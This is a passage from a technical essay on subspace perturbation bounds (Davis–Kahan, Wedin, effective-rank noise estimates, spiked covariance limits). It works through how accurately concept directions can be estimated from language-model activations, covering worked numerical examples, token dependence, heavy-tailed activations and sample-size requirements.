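‖sin Θ‖F ≤ 2(2σ₁ + ‖E‖) min(√k ‖E‖, ‖E‖F) / (σₖ² − σₖ₊₁²).

Like the symmetric version, this theorem holds for noise of any size. Its proof applies the symmetric theorem to MᵀM for the right singular vectors and to MMᵀ for the left ones, which is why the gap is between squared singular values. Squaring can loosen the bound, because MᵀM can differ from its population counterpart by as much as (2σ₁ + ‖E‖)‖E‖. A large σ₁ therefore increases the noise term even when it is far from the cut. In the example, the bound is about 32, far above √3, the maximum possible distance between the subspaces. If all three singular values were 80, the bound would be about 8.

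Their statement sets the first dropped squared singular value to minus infinity when the analyst keeps as many directions as the rank of M\*. This convention needs correcting because it makes the gap infinite and the bound zero, which cannot be right for a noisy rank-3 matrix in 4,096 dimensions. The calculation above uses 0 instead.

Wedin's theorem gives a tighter bound with a different mixed gap. The block-matrix argument still works if M and M\* are swapped, and the gap is then the last kept singular value of M minus the first dropped one of M\*. Cai and Zhang (2016), in *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics*, state the theorem this way. Noise raises the third singular value from 80 to about 103, and the dropped singular values of M\* are zero, so the gap is about 103. The sine is then at most 68.5/103 ≈ 0.67, which corresponds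 to an angle of about 42 degrees. This calculation requires knowing that M\* has rank 3, which an analyst with real concept vectors would have to assume.

### The actual errors on the two sides

For Gaussian noise and large matrices, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi derive the limiting angle between each estimated singular vector and the true one. Their noise has variance 1/d, so a singular value σ in the example corresponds to σ/64 in their formulas, and their ratio of dimensions is 20/4,096. Converted back to unit noise, the error of the activation direction is

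sin² θ = d(m + σ²) / (σ²(σ² + d)),

and the error of the concept weights is

sin² θ = m(d + σ²) / (σ²(σ² + m)).

The same paper gives the limit of the observed singular value, whose square is (σ² + d)(σ² + m)/σ².

| True singular value | Observed singular value | Error of the activation direction | Error of the concept weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 405 | 9° | 0.6° |
| 200 | 210 | 18° | 1.3° |
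| 80 | 103 | 39° | 4.1° |

The remaining 17 observed singular values are pure noise and lie between about 60 and 68. In the limit, each estimated direction has no overlap with the other true directions, so the three angles in each column are also the principal angles of the three-dimensional subspace. Using the observed singular value of 103 in the first formula instead of the true value of 80 would give 32 degrees, which underestimates the error.

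These formulas hold in the limit of large matrices, and 20 columns is not many. Simulations by Cai and Zhang show how accurate they are at realistic sizes. In one setting, a 1,000×20 matrix had five singular values equal to 30 and unit noise. On the 1,000-dimensional side, the average squared sine per direction was 0.534, and the formula gives 0.538. In all eight settings, the formula for the taller side is within about 6% of the simulated average. The formula for the shorter side is less accurate, giving 0.046 in the 1,000×20 setting when the simulated average was 0.036. Most of this difference probably arises because five of the 20 dimensions belong to the kept subspace, which leaves only 15 for the estimation error.

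An exact identity explains the activation-side angles. Lyu and Wang (2021), in *An exact sin Θ formula for matrix perturbation analysis and its applications*, derive formulas for the overlap between the estimated directions and the dropped ones. If M\* has rank k, their formula for the j-th left singular vector reduces to

(part of ûⱼ outside the true subspace) = (part of Ev̂ⱼ outside it) / σ̂ⱼ,

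where the hats mark quantities computed from M. The concept weights v̂ⱼ are nearly correct, so Ev̂ⱼ is close to a random vector with 4,096 entries of variance 1, and its length is about 64. Dividing 64 by the observed singular values 405, 210 and 103 gives sines of 0.16, 0.30 and 0.62, in agreement with the table.

The concept weights are accurate for a different reason. They are the eigenvectors of the 20×20 matrix MᵀM, to which the noise contributes EᵀE. Each diagonal entry of EᵀE is a sum of 4,096 squared noise terms, so it is close to 4,096, while the off-diagonal entries are typically around 64 in magnitude. Most of EᵀE is therefore a multiple of the identity matrix, which raises every eigenvalue equally without rotating the eigenvectors.

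### Why the two sides need separate bounds

Wedin's theorem gives one bound for both the left and right subspaces, and the larger error determines it. In the example, even the favorable version allows an error of 42 degrees on the concept side, where the actual error is about 4 degrees. This is partly due to the block matrix. Lyu and Wang point out that symmetrizing a rectangular matrix can force the left and right subspaces to share a bound that depends on properties of both.

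Cai and Zhang bound the sides separately. If M\* has rank k and the noise entries are independent with unit variance and thin tails, the expected squared sine of the largest angle is at most a constant times

d(σₖ² + m) / σₖ⁴ for the activation directions, and

m(σₖ² + d) / σₖ⁴ for the concept weights.

The numerators are the same as in the exact formulas. Cai and Zhang also prove matching lower bounds, so no other estimator can beat either rate by more than a constant factor across all matrices whose k-th singular value is at least σₖ. When there are many more coordinates than concepts, the activation side is always harder to estimate. At σ = 80, its squared sine is about 77 times that of the concept side.

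The two sides also become recoverable at different signal strengths. Ignoring constants, Wedin's theorem requires σₖ² to exceed d + m, or σₖ to exceed about 64 in the example. The separate bound for the concept side requires σₖ² to exceed only √(dm) + m, or σₖ to exceed about 17. This is close to Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's detection threshold, (dm)^(1/4) ≈ 17. In their limit, when the signal is below this threshold, the leading singular vectors have no overlap with the true ones on either side.

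If the example had a direction with a singular value of 40, its concept weights would be off by only 12 degrees, but its activation direction would be off by 59 degrees. A plot of the concepts along this component would be roughly right, because its coordinates are the concept weights multiplied by the singular value. An analyst could correctly conclude from it that the component separates excited from calm emotions. But about 73% of the squared length of the activation direction would be noise, so using it to score new texts or steer the model would work much less well than the analyst would expect from the plot.

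Cai and Zhang have a sharper inequality for a single side that applies to any noise matrix. For the concept side, let a be the smallest singular value of MV\*, and let z be the norm of the part of M that uses only concept weights perpendicular to V\* and falls within the column space of MV\*. Then

sin θₖ ≤ az / (a² − σ̂ₖ₊₁²),

provided the denominator is positive. In the example, a is about 102 and σ̂₄ is about 68. Only a 3×17 block of independent noise contributes to z, which is therefore about 6. The inequality limits the error of the concept weights to about 6 degrees, close to the actual 4. Their main theorem for arbitrary noise, which gives a separate bound for each side, exceeds 1 for both sides here. A one-sided bound is thus not always informative, and it matters which noise terms it uses.

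### More texts per concept

The example's singular values are measured relative to the noise in each entry, which depends on the number of texts. If a coordinate has standard deviation s across texts of the same kind, and the analyst averages n independent texts with the concept and n′ without it, the variance of the noise in that entry of M is

s²(1/n + 1/n′).

With 1,200 texts on each side, the standard deviation of the noise is about 4% of s. Halving it requires four times as many texts.

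Quadrupling the texts in the example has the same effect as doubling the true singular values to 800, 400 and 160 with unit noise. The errors in the activation directions fall from 9, 18 and 39 degrees to about 5, 9 and 22. Reducing the third error to 10 degrees would take about 21 times the original number of texts.

Adding concepts can help as much as adding texts. If 20 more concepts vary along the same three directions to the same degree as the first 20, every true singular value grows by a factor of √2. The third angle drops to about 29 degrees, and doubling the texts for the original 20 concepts would give almost the same result. Accuracy on the activation side depends roughly on the total number of texts. The new concepts must vary along the same directions, because unrelated ones would add noise without strengthening the signal.

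### Shared texts and unequal noise

Noise can be independent in every entry only if each of the 20 differences is computed from separate texts. If an analyst saves effort by subtracting the same neutral baseline from every concept's average, the baseline's sampling error appears in all 20 columns, where it adds up instead of averaging out.

Suppose the baseline has as many texts as each concept, and the noise in each entry still has variance 1, half of it from the baseline. The combination that weights all concepts equally now has a noise variance of 10.5, and ‖E‖ rises from 68.5 to about 207. If the true concept differences average to zero across the 20 concepts, this shared error adds a component with a singular value of about 207. The third true direction has an observed singular value of only about 92, so it now ranks fourth, and an analyst who kept three components would drop it and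 keep a direction made of sampling error.

Subtracting the mean across concepts from every column cancels the baseline and its error. Sofroniew and colleagues centered their emotion vectors this way. Centering also removes any real component that all the concepts share, which the analyst may want to keep. The alternative is to use more baseline texts. With 20 times as many baseline texts as texts per concept, the noise variance along the equal-weight combination falls back to 1.

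In general, each concept vector is a weighted sum of individual texts' activations, with the weights stored in a design matrix. The operator norm of the noise in M is at most the norm of the text-level noise times the norm of the design matrix. Davison and Ward (2026), in *Community Detection from Aggregated Relational Data*, analyze a similar structure in social surveys where people report how many of their friends belong to various groups. Every answer draws on the same underlying network, and the noise term in their signal-to-noise condition is proportional to the norm of the design matrix. Their guarantees concern networks, but the design matrix's norm can also be used to spot problems with shared texts. The squared norm is 2/n for 20 separate contrasts with n texts on each side, but 21/n if the contrasts share a baseline of n texts.

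Overlap can also reduce noise. If each text with the concept is paired with a text on the same topic without the concept, the topic's effect on the activations largely cancels in the difference.

Unequal numbers of texts per concept cause another problem. If one concept in the example had a sixteenth as many texts as the others, the noise in each entry of its column would have a standard deviation of 4, and the column's noise vector would have a length of about 256. That exceeds the second and third true singular values, so one of the leading components would mostly reflect that concept's sampling error. Dividing each column by its noise level prevents this. If M\* has exactly rank k, the rescaling does not change the subspace its columns span. Otherwise, it changes the population subspace too, because it gives more weight to the better-measured concepts.

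Noise can also differ between coordinates or be correlated across them. For the related problem of clustering with correlated features, Cai and Zhang suggest multiplying the data by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the noise covariance, so that the noise is uncorrelated and has equal variance in all coordinates. An analyst who does this with concept vectors must then multiply the estimated directions by Σ^(1/2) to return to the original activation space. The method requires a known or well-estimated Σ, and Cai and Zhang left the case of an unknown Σ to future research. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, the analyst would have to estimate more than 8 million distinct entries of Σ from a finite sample of texts.

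## How large the sampling noise is in activation data

The Davis–Kahan and Wedin bounds divide ‖E‖ by a gap. An analyst cannot compute ‖E‖ from the sample, because E depends on the unknown population matrix, so its typical size has to be derived from probability theory. In the stacked-vector example, every entry of E had the same variance, and ‖E‖ was close to √d + √m. The covariance estimator needs a different calculation, because its noise is larger along directions in which the activations vary more.

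### Effective rank

Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, consider n independent Gaussian vectors with mean zero. They prove that the expected value of ‖E‖ is of the order of

λ₁ max(√(r/n), r/n),

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the population covariance and r is its effective rank. "Of the order of" means that the ratio of the two quantities stays between two fixed constants, whatever the eigenvalues and the number of dimensions. The upper half of the result also holds for sub-Gaussian vectors, whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with a similar variance.

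A second paper, Koltchinskii and Lounici (2015), in *Normal approximation and concentration of spectral projectors of sample covariance*, defines the effective rank as the trace of the covariance divided by its largest eigenvalue:

r = (λ₁ + … + λₚ) / λ₁.

The effective rank is the reciprocal of the first principal component's share of the variance. If that component explains half of the variance, the effective rank is 2, whether the activations have 100 coordinates or 5,000. It equals the number of dimensions p only if the variance is the same in every direction. *Asymptotically Efficient Estimation of Smooth Functionals of Covariance Operators* (2017) points out that the effective rank can be far smaller than p when the eigenvalues decay quickly. For eigenvalues 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, it stays below 1.65 in any number of dimensions.

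Older bounds have p in place of r because their proofs cover the unit sphere with a grid of up to 9ᵖ points and bound the noise at every point. This treats a direction with almost no variance the same as the leading one, even though it contributes little noise.

The proof of the lower bound by Koltchinskii and Lounici shows where most of the noise can come from. It takes one direction and looks at the sample covariances between the coordinate along it and all the coordinates perpendicular to it. In the population, these covariances are zero if the direction is an eigenvector. In a sample, the covariance between the first and j-th eigenvector coordinates has variance λ₁λⱼ/n. Together, these errors form a vector whose length is about √(λ₁(λ₂ + … + λₚ)/n), and ‖E‖ is at least that large. When r is below n, the general formula is nearly the same expression, because

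λ₁√(r/n) = √(λ₁(λ₁ + … + λₚ)/n).

The noise can be large even when the effective rank is low. Increasing λ₁ while holding the other eigenvalues fixed lowers the effective rank, but it raises both factors under the square root and therefore the noise.

A lucky sample is unlikely to make ‖E‖ much smaller than its expected value. If r is at most n, then with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ, ‖E‖ is within a constant times λ₁ max(√(t/n), t/n) of that value.

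Some papers on language models use the same name for a different quantity. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) divide each eigenvalue by the trace, take the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares, and divide that by the number of eigenvalues. For the three-direction example, the exponential of the entropy is about 839, while the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue is about 21. Using 839 instead of 21 in the formula for ‖E‖ would overstate the noise by a factor of about 6.

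### The bound in the three-direction example

In the three-direction example, with its 2,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the trace is 50 + 20 + 4 + 997 = 1,071, so the effective rank is 1,071/50 ≈ 21.4. The formula gives

50 × √(21.4/2,000) ≈ 5.2

for ‖E‖, up to the unknown constant. With the full dimension of 1,000 in place of the effective rank, it would give 35.

The constant is close to 1 here. Han (2022), in *Exact Spectral Norm Error of Sample Covariance*, found the best possible constants for a bound of this form. For large effective ranks, the expected value of ‖E‖ is at most about λ₁(2√(r/n) + r/n), which is 10.9 in the example. This bound is accurate when all directions have the same variance. Han also gives a sharper formula for covariances in which a few directions have larger variances and the rest have equal ones. The formula gives 5.3, with an error term of order 1, when applied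 to the leading direction alone with the remaining 999 variances treated as 1.

If ‖E‖ is 5.2, the population-gap version of the Davis–Kahan theorem bounds the sine of the largest angle by 2 × 5.2/3 ≈ 3.4, which certifies nothing about the three-dimensional subspace. Setting the bound to a target sine s and solving for the number of vectors gives

n = r (2λ₁ / (s × gap))².

The bound falls to 1 only at about 24,000 vectors. Lowering it to 0.44, or an angle of 26 degrees, takes roughly 120,000, although the actual error is typically about that size with just 2,000.

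| Directions kept | Eigengap | Bound on the sine with 2,000 vectors | Vectors needed for a bound of 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 0.34 | 1,200 |
| First two | 16 | 0.65 | 4,300 |
| All three | 3 | 3.4 | 120,000 |

The noise and the effective rank are the same in every row. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the gap, so adding the third direction multiplies it by 28. An analyst who can collect 5,000 vectors could certify the first two directions to within 26 degrees but would have no guarantee for a subspace that includes the third.

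These calculations use the population eigenvalues, which we know only because the example is artificial. With real activations, the analyst has to estimate λ₁, the trace and the gap from the same sample, and the gap is the hardest to estimate when it is small compared with the noise.

### Tokens from the same text are not independent

Twenty 100-token texts yield 2,000 activation vectors, but these contain much less information than 2,000 independent vectors, because tokens in the same text share a topic, an author and often a sentence.

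*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured this dependence in two language models by projecting each token's activation onto the span of earlier activations in the same text. A context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the activation's variance. The correlations between tokens also changed with their position in the text, so no single correction factor applies at every position.

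*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence that continuity within the document matters. It represents each activation with a small set of learned features and tests whether the features of earlier tokens help reconstruct the current activation. They did, though less so for tokens farther back, and the benefit disappeared when the earlier features came from shuffled documents.

The effect on ‖E‖ is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose the activations are Gaussian and every coordinate has the same correlation c between any two tokens of a text. An entry of the sample covariance averages products of two coordinates, and the correlation between these products is c². A text with m tokens then counts as

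m / (1 + (m − 1)c²)

independent vectors. If c is 0.5, a text of 100 tokens counts as about 3.9 vectors, and no text, however long, counts as more than 4.

In the three-direction example, suppose the 2,000 vectors came from 20 such texts. They would carry about as much information as 78 independent vectors, and ‖E‖ would rise from about 5 to about 26. Even the bound for the first direction alone would then exceed 1. Collecting 10,000 tokens from the same 20 texts would barely reduce the noise, but taking one token from each of 2,000 texts would return it to its original level.

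The 80% figure cannot be used as c in this formula because it measures how well hundreds of earlier activations jointly predict the current one. Without a good estimate of the correlations, an analyst can set n to the number of texts. This is somewhat pessimistic if distant tokens are nearly independent, but much more accurate than counting tokens if they are strongly correlated.

The same reasoning applies to prompts written from templates. Sharma and colleagues recorded one activation per prompt, at the last token, which avoids dependence between tokens. But if 2,000 such prompts came from 40 templates filled in with different names and objects, prompts from the same template would share variation, and the relevant n could be closer to 40. The template is also the natural unit for resampling.

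Nakakita, Alquier and Imaizumi (2022), in *Dimension-free Bounds for Sum of Dependent Matrices and Operators with Heavy-Tailed Distribution*, prove a bound on ‖E‖ for dependent data that still depends on the effective rank and not on the number of dimensions. For bounded data, the noise still shrinks as 1/√n, and dependence enters through a coefficient Γ that measures how much earlier observations change the expected behavior of later ones. The bound's form is more useful than its numerical values because, as the preprint states it, multiplying all the data by a constant changes the two sides by different powers of that constant. The inequality would therefore fail for data measured in large enough units.

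### Heavy tails and massive activations

The Gaussian formula also assumes that extreme values are rare. Along a single direction with variance v, the standard deviation of the sample variance is approximately

v√((κ − 1)/n),

where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. With a kurtosis of about 100, the sample variance fluctuates seven times as much, and matching the Gaussian accuracy takes about 49 times as many vectors. In the theorem of Nakakita and colleagues, heavy tails can even make the noise shrink more slowly than 1/√n.

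Language models do have coordinates like this. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a few coordinates reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical magnitude in every trained transformer examined so far. These massive activations occur at a single token position and hardly change between inputs. Removing them can make the model worse, so they are not measurement errors.

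Massive activations carry little information about most concepts, though. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) compares inputs from several tasks in Qwen3-4B. Once a massive activation appears, the activation vector that contains it keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers, whatever the task, so it does little to distinguish refusals from recipes.

The size of the largest activations varies a lot between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a maximum of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. In the models with very large middle-layer activations, one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers. In models like Llama-3-8B, it took hundreds of components.

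Suppose we add one such coordinate to the three-direction example, and it equals 500 in one vector out of a hundred and zero in the rest, independently of the concept. Its variance is about 2,475, so the effective rank falls from 21 to 1.4. But the Gaussian formula now puts ‖E‖ at about 66, up from 5. The analyst has to keep four directions instead of three to include the concept. The gap is still 3, so the bound rises from 3.4 to 44.

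Even 66 is far too low, because the coordinate is not Gaussian. Its kurtosis is about 98, and the standard deviation of its sample variance is about 545. The coordinate's diagonal entry in E is typically much larger than the rest of the matrix. The concept is no harder to estimate than before, and deleting the coordinate brings ‖E‖ back to about 5.

With real activations, the problem arises mainly when an analyst pools tokens from all positions. If every text contributes one vector from the same position, subtracting the mean removes any value that never changes. Leaving out the affected token also works. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged each story from its 50th token onward, which probably excluded any massive activation near the beginning. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation is another option, but it changes the population subspace as well as the noise.

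### Sample sizes for sparse autoencoders

Some recent papers on language models combine Davis–Kahan with a bound on ‖E‖. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this to estimate how many activations are needed to learn a multidimensional feature. A sparse autoencoder is a network that reconstructs each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It can split a circular feature, such as the months of the year, across many of these directions. Their version learns small groups of directions, so that one group can hold a whole feature.

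The number of activations affects computing time. On Mistral-7B, computing the activations for a million tokens took about 25 times as long as training the autoencoder on them.

Their theorem assumes independent activations spread uniformly over a sphere of radius t inside a feature's k-dimensional subspace, without noise or other features. The covariance is then t²/k in every direction inside the subspace and zero outside, so the eigengap is t²/k. They bound ‖E‖ with a standard matrix inequality and insert the result into Davis–Kahan with the factor of 2. With probability at least 1 − δ, every activation of the feature lies within a distance ε of the estimated subspace if

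n ≥ 128 k² log(2d/δ) t²/ε²,

where d is the number of coordinates.

Two activations from a noiseless circle in 4,096 dimensions are enough to recover its plane exactly, provided they do not lie on one line through the origin, because without noise every activation lies in the plane. For an error of at most a tenth of the radius and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 615,000 activations. The effective rank in this model is k = 2, so the formula of Koltchinskii and Lounici would reduce the requirement to about 800, up to a constant. All of E lies within the plane and so cannot tilt it, but the bound still includes E.

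Dalili and Mahdavi claim only that their number of activations is sufficient. They compare it with the number needed for every direction of a split feature to receive at least one example, a number that can grow exponentially with k. The exact answer makes that comparison more favorable to learning subspaces. These numbers don't show how many activations a real feature requires, because other features and noise would push its activations out of the subspace.

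### Few-shot fine-tuning with LoRA

The calculation in *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (Subedi, Shen and Zhao, 2026) is closer to real data. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two narrow matrices to each selected weight matrix. One of these matrices determines which activation directions the update can use at first. Subedi and colleagues set these directions to the leading principal components of the activations on the training examples, which may number as few as 16.

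They bound the expected Frobenius sin-theta distance for k directions by a constant times

√k (λ₁/gap)(√(r/N) + r/N),

or by √k if that is smaller, where N is the number of examples. This is the effective-rank formula divided by the eigengap. They warn that it is "not a finite-sample theorem for transformer fine-tuning", because activations need not be independent or sub-Gaussian, and their covariance need not consist of a few strong directions above a flat background.

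Their measurements support the last of these reservations. In BERT's activations for the special token used in classification, the first eight components explained 38% of the variance on a set of news articles and 46% on film reviews. The eigenvalues decreased steadily, with no large gap between them. Both percentages are probably too high, because they come from 64 examples, and a centered sample of that size spreads its variance over at most 63 nonzero eigenvalues.

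They also compared subspaces estimated from small samples with one estimated from the full training set. The error was stable when there were many examples per dimension and rose rapidly once there were about ten times as many dimensions as examples, which is about 77 examples for BERT's 768 dimensions. This agrees with the trend the formula predicts, but the threshold may not carry over to other models, and Subedi and colleagues note that it also depends on the spectrum. In the three-direction example, the ratio of dimensions to vectors is 0.5 whether the analyst keeps two directions or three, but the bound requires 28 times as many vectors for three.

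### The ratio of noise to gap as a diagnostic

If ‖E‖ divided by the gap limits the error, an estimate of that ratio might predict which subspaces are reliable. *When Can We Trust the Matching Principle?* (Rajput, 2026) tests this idea with a trust ratio τ, a high-probability bound on ‖E‖ divided by the eigengap. The Davis–Kahan bound on the sine is then 2τ, which is uninformative once τ reaches 1/2. In the three-direction example, with 5.2 for the noise, τ is 1.7 for the subspace spanned by all three directions and 0.32 for the one spanned by the first two.

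Rajput computed the ratio τ on three real datasets, using differences between inputs with the same label, such as an image before and after a small rotation. The correlation between τ and the error of the estimated subspace was 0.69 for network features of office objects, 0.87 for network features of motion-sensor recordings, and 0.92 for raw pixel differences between images of clothing. These correlations are encouraging, but both τ and the error fall as the sample grows, so even a crude version of the ratio would probably correlate with the error across sample sizes. The results also come from a single study by one independent researcher, which did not test any language models.

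The result depends on how the noise is estimated. On the office objects, a standard bound based on the full number of dimensions made τ 5 to 10 times larger than the practical version used for the correlations. With the larger value, the method would never have used an estimated direction, even though using the directions improved accuracy in three of four settings. Similarly, in the three-direction example, Rajput's full-dimension formula gives a noise of 31 and a τ of about 10, six times the value based on the effective rank.

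The practical version replaces the number of dimensions with four times the number of directions kept. It then takes the smaller of the resulting estimate and the measured difference between covariance matrices from two parts of the sample. This method has no theoretical guarantee and can underestimate the noise. For the three-direction example, it gives a noise level of about 3.1, well below the 5.3 from Han's formula. An analyst can avoid the arbitrary factor of four by using the trace and the largest eigenvalue.

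The thresholds are also empirical. On real data, the method relies fully on the estimated directions if the practical τ is at most 1 and ignores them if it is at least 8, so it often uses directions for which Davis–Kahan offers no guarantee. On the motion-sensor data, removing the estimated directions made a classifier worse at all six sample sizes. Rajput treats this as a case where caution based on τ was justified, but also reports that the directions to be removed overlapped with those the classifier needed. More data would reduce τ but not that overlap.

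## The typical error of each direction and why the bounds overstate it

The Davis–Kahan and Wedin bounds hold for every perturbation of a given size, including the one that rotates the subspace most. In the three-direction example, a quite small perturbation, with operator norm just over 1.5, could turn the estimate by 90 degrees. It would lower the variance along the third direction from 4 to just under 2.5 and raise the variance along one dropped direction from 1 to just over 2.5, reversing their order.

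The sampling noise has a norm of about 5, but almost none of it falls in the plane of those two directions. With 2,000 vectors, the sampling error in the covariance between the two directions is typically about 0.045, and the errors in their variances are about 0.13 and 0.03. Wang (2024), in *Analysis of Singular Subspaces Under Random Perturbations*, describes the classical bounds as precise estimates for the worst case. For random noise, we can instead calculate the error of a typical sample.

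### How small noise changes the projector

Let uᵢ be the eigenvectors of M\*, with eigenvalues λᵢ, and let Eⱼᵢ = uⱼᵀEuᵢ be the noise connecting directions i and j. Let P be the projector onto the k leading eigenvectors of M\*, P̂ the projector onto those of M, and Δ = P̂ − P. If the noise is small, two facts determine Δ.

The first is that P̂² = P̂, because P̂ is a projector. Substituting P + Δ and ignoring Δ², which is much smaller than Δ, gives

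PΔ + ΔP = Δ.

Between two kept directions, the left-hand side contains the entry of Δ twice and the right-hand side contains it once, so the entry must be zero. Between two dropped directions, the left-hand side is zero, so the entry is zero again. Only the entries between a kept and a dropped direction remain.

The second fact is that P̂M = MP̂, because P̂ and M have the same eigenvectors. Ignoring the products of Δ and E leaves

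ΔM\* + PE = M\*Δ + EP.

Now multiply by uⱼᵀ from the left and by uᵢ from the right, where j is dropped and i is kept. The term with PE vanishes because P sends uⱼ to zero, and the rest becomes λᵢΔⱼᵢ = λⱼΔⱼᵢ + Eⱼᵢ. Therefore

Δⱼᵢ = Eⱼᵢ / (λᵢ − λⱼ).

Each entry of the noise has its own denominator, the difference between the two eigenvalues it connects. The Davis–Kahan theorem divides all of the noise by the smallest of these differences. Jirak and Wahl (2022), in *Quantitative limit theorems and bootstrap approximations for empirical spectral projectors*, give this expansion for any block of neighboring eigenvalues. Since the squared Frobenius norm of P̂ − P is twice the sum of the squared sines, and since Δ contains each entry twice,

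sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θₖ ≈ Σ Eⱼᵢ² / (λᵢ − λⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all kept i and dropped j.

For a single eigenvalue, Koltchinskii and Lounici bound the terms that the first-order formula ignores by 14 times the squared ratio of ‖E‖ to the gap. This bound is about 42 for the third direction of the example, but two projectors can never differ by more than 1 in the operator norm. The bound is therefore uninformative there, and the first-order formula needs a separate check, which the high-dimensional limit below provides.

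### The expected error under Gaussian sampling

For Gaussian data, the coordinates of an activation along two different eigenvectors are independent. The entry Eⱼᵢ is the average of n products of such coordinates, so its mean is zero and its variance is λᵢλⱼ/n. The expected sum of squared sines is then approximately

(1/n) Σ λᵢλⱼ / (λᵢ − λⱼ)²,

again over all kept i and dropped j. Koltchinskii and Lounici prove the version for a single eigenvalue, with an additional factor of 2 because they measure the squared norm of P̂ − P.

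Because of the factor 1/n, doubling the number of independent vectors halves the squared sines. The product λᵢλⱼ is the strength of the noise between the two directions, which grows with the variance along either one. The denominator is the squared gap for that pair. Each dropped direction adds to the sum, so many of them can cause a large error even if each adds very little. Pairs of kept directions do not appear in the sum because mixing between them does not change the subspace.

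Each term depends only on the ratio of the two eigenvalues. Multiplying every activation by 10 raises λᵢλⱼ and (λᵢ − λⱼ)² by the same factor, so the error doesn't change. A gap of 3 is therefore large relative to variances of 4 and 1 but very small relative to 100 and 97.

In the three-direction example, all 997 dropped directions have variance 1, so each kept direction contributes 997λ/(λ − 1)² divided by 2,000. For each kept direction, the noise column in this table gives the typical length of the vector of its 997 noise entries.

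| Direction | Variance | Noise toward dropped directions | Gap to dropped directions | Expected squared sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 5.0 | 49 | 0.010 |
| Second | 20 | 3.2 | 19 | 0.028 |
| Third | 4 | 1.4 | 3 | 0.22 |

The third direction accounts for about 85% of the total. It has the least noise of the three, but its gap is so much smaller that its squared sine is 21 times that of the first direction. Trailing directions generally behave this way because, as the variance λ of a kept direction approaches that of the dropped ones, the squared gap goes to zero while the noise shrinks only slightly.

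The Davis–Kahan bound for this subspace is as high as 3.4 because it combines the largest noise, which belongs to the first direction, with the smallest gap, which belongs to the third. As the table shows, no direction in the example has both.

The size of the error varies little between samples, because it is the sum of 997 small random contributions. A variance formula by Koltchinskii and Lounici gives a standard deviation of about 0.01 for the squared sine of the third angle, so that angle would usually stay within a degree or two of its typical value.

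The formula can underestimate the error for activations that are not Gaussian. Uncorrelated coordinates may still be large in the same texts, for example if some texts produce longer activation vectors than others. If the activation vector is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random positive number, the squared sines grow by a factor of κ/3, where κ is the kurtosis of a single coordinate, so a kurtosis of 6 would double them. As in the formula for ‖E‖, n must count independent vectors, not tokens.

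### The limit in high dimensions

The first-order formula treats the sample variances of the dropped directions as if they were all 1, but with 2,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions they vary widely. *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model* (Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone, 2013) summarizes what happens when the number of dimensions d and the number of vectors n grow together at a fixed ratio γ = d/n. If every direction has a population variance of 1, the sample eigenvalues spread over the interval from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)². In the example, γ is 0.5 and the interval is 0.09 to 2.9.

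The eigenvalues of the concept directions shift too. Let ℓ = λ − 1 be a concept direction's variance above the background. Its sample eigenvalue converges to λ(1 + γ/ℓ), which gives 50.5, 20.5 and 4.67. The third sample eigenvalue is only about 1.75 above the largest noise eigenvalue, although the population gap is 3.

In the same limit, the angle between each estimated direction and the true one satisfies

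cos²θ = (1 − γ/ℓ²) / (1 + γ/ℓ)

if ℓ is greater than √γ. Otherwise, the cosine is zero. Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*, described this abrupt change for Gaussian data. Johnstone and Yang (2018), in *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models*, collect the proofs for non-Gaussian data with finite fourth moments. Both Johnstone and Yang and Donoho and colleagues use ℓ for the whole eigenvalue, so in their notation the threshold is 1 + √γ.

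For the three directions in the example, ℓ is 49, 19 and 3, and the angles are 5.8, 9.5 and 26 degrees. The squared sines are 0.010, 0.027 and 0.19, so the first-order formula is nearly exact for the first two directions and about 17% too high for the third. In the limit, each estimated direction is orthogonal to the other true concept directions, so these are also the principal angles of the three-dimensional subspace.

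The proof by Johnstone and Yang helps to explain where the two formulas differ. They split the estimated direction into a part a within the concept subspace and a part b outside it, and split the sample covariance S into blocks in the same way. The eigenvector equation then gives

b = (λ̂I − S₂₂)⁻¹S₂₁a,

where S₂₂ is the sample covariance of the background and S₂₁ is the noise that connects the concept to it. Replacing λ̂ with λ and S₂₂ with the identity matrix gives the first-order result, tan²θ ≈ γλ/ℓ². Keeping the actual spread of the background eigenvalues gives

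tan²θ = γλ / (ℓ² − γ).

The only change is the γ subtracted in the denominator. It has little effect when ℓ² is large, but it makes the tangent grow without bound as ℓ² falls to γ.

### The detection threshold

At ℓ = √γ, the limit λ(1 + γ/ℓ) equals (1 + √γ)², the largest eigenvalue that the background produces by itself, so the concept direction no longer stands out. The leading sample eigenvector is then whichever combination of background and concept directions varied most in this sample, and in the limit it has no overlap with the concept direction. With γ = 0.5, a direction needs a variance above about 1.71 to be detectable. If its variance is 1.5, principal component analysis still returns a direction with a sample variance of about 2.9, but this direction is perpendicular to the concept.

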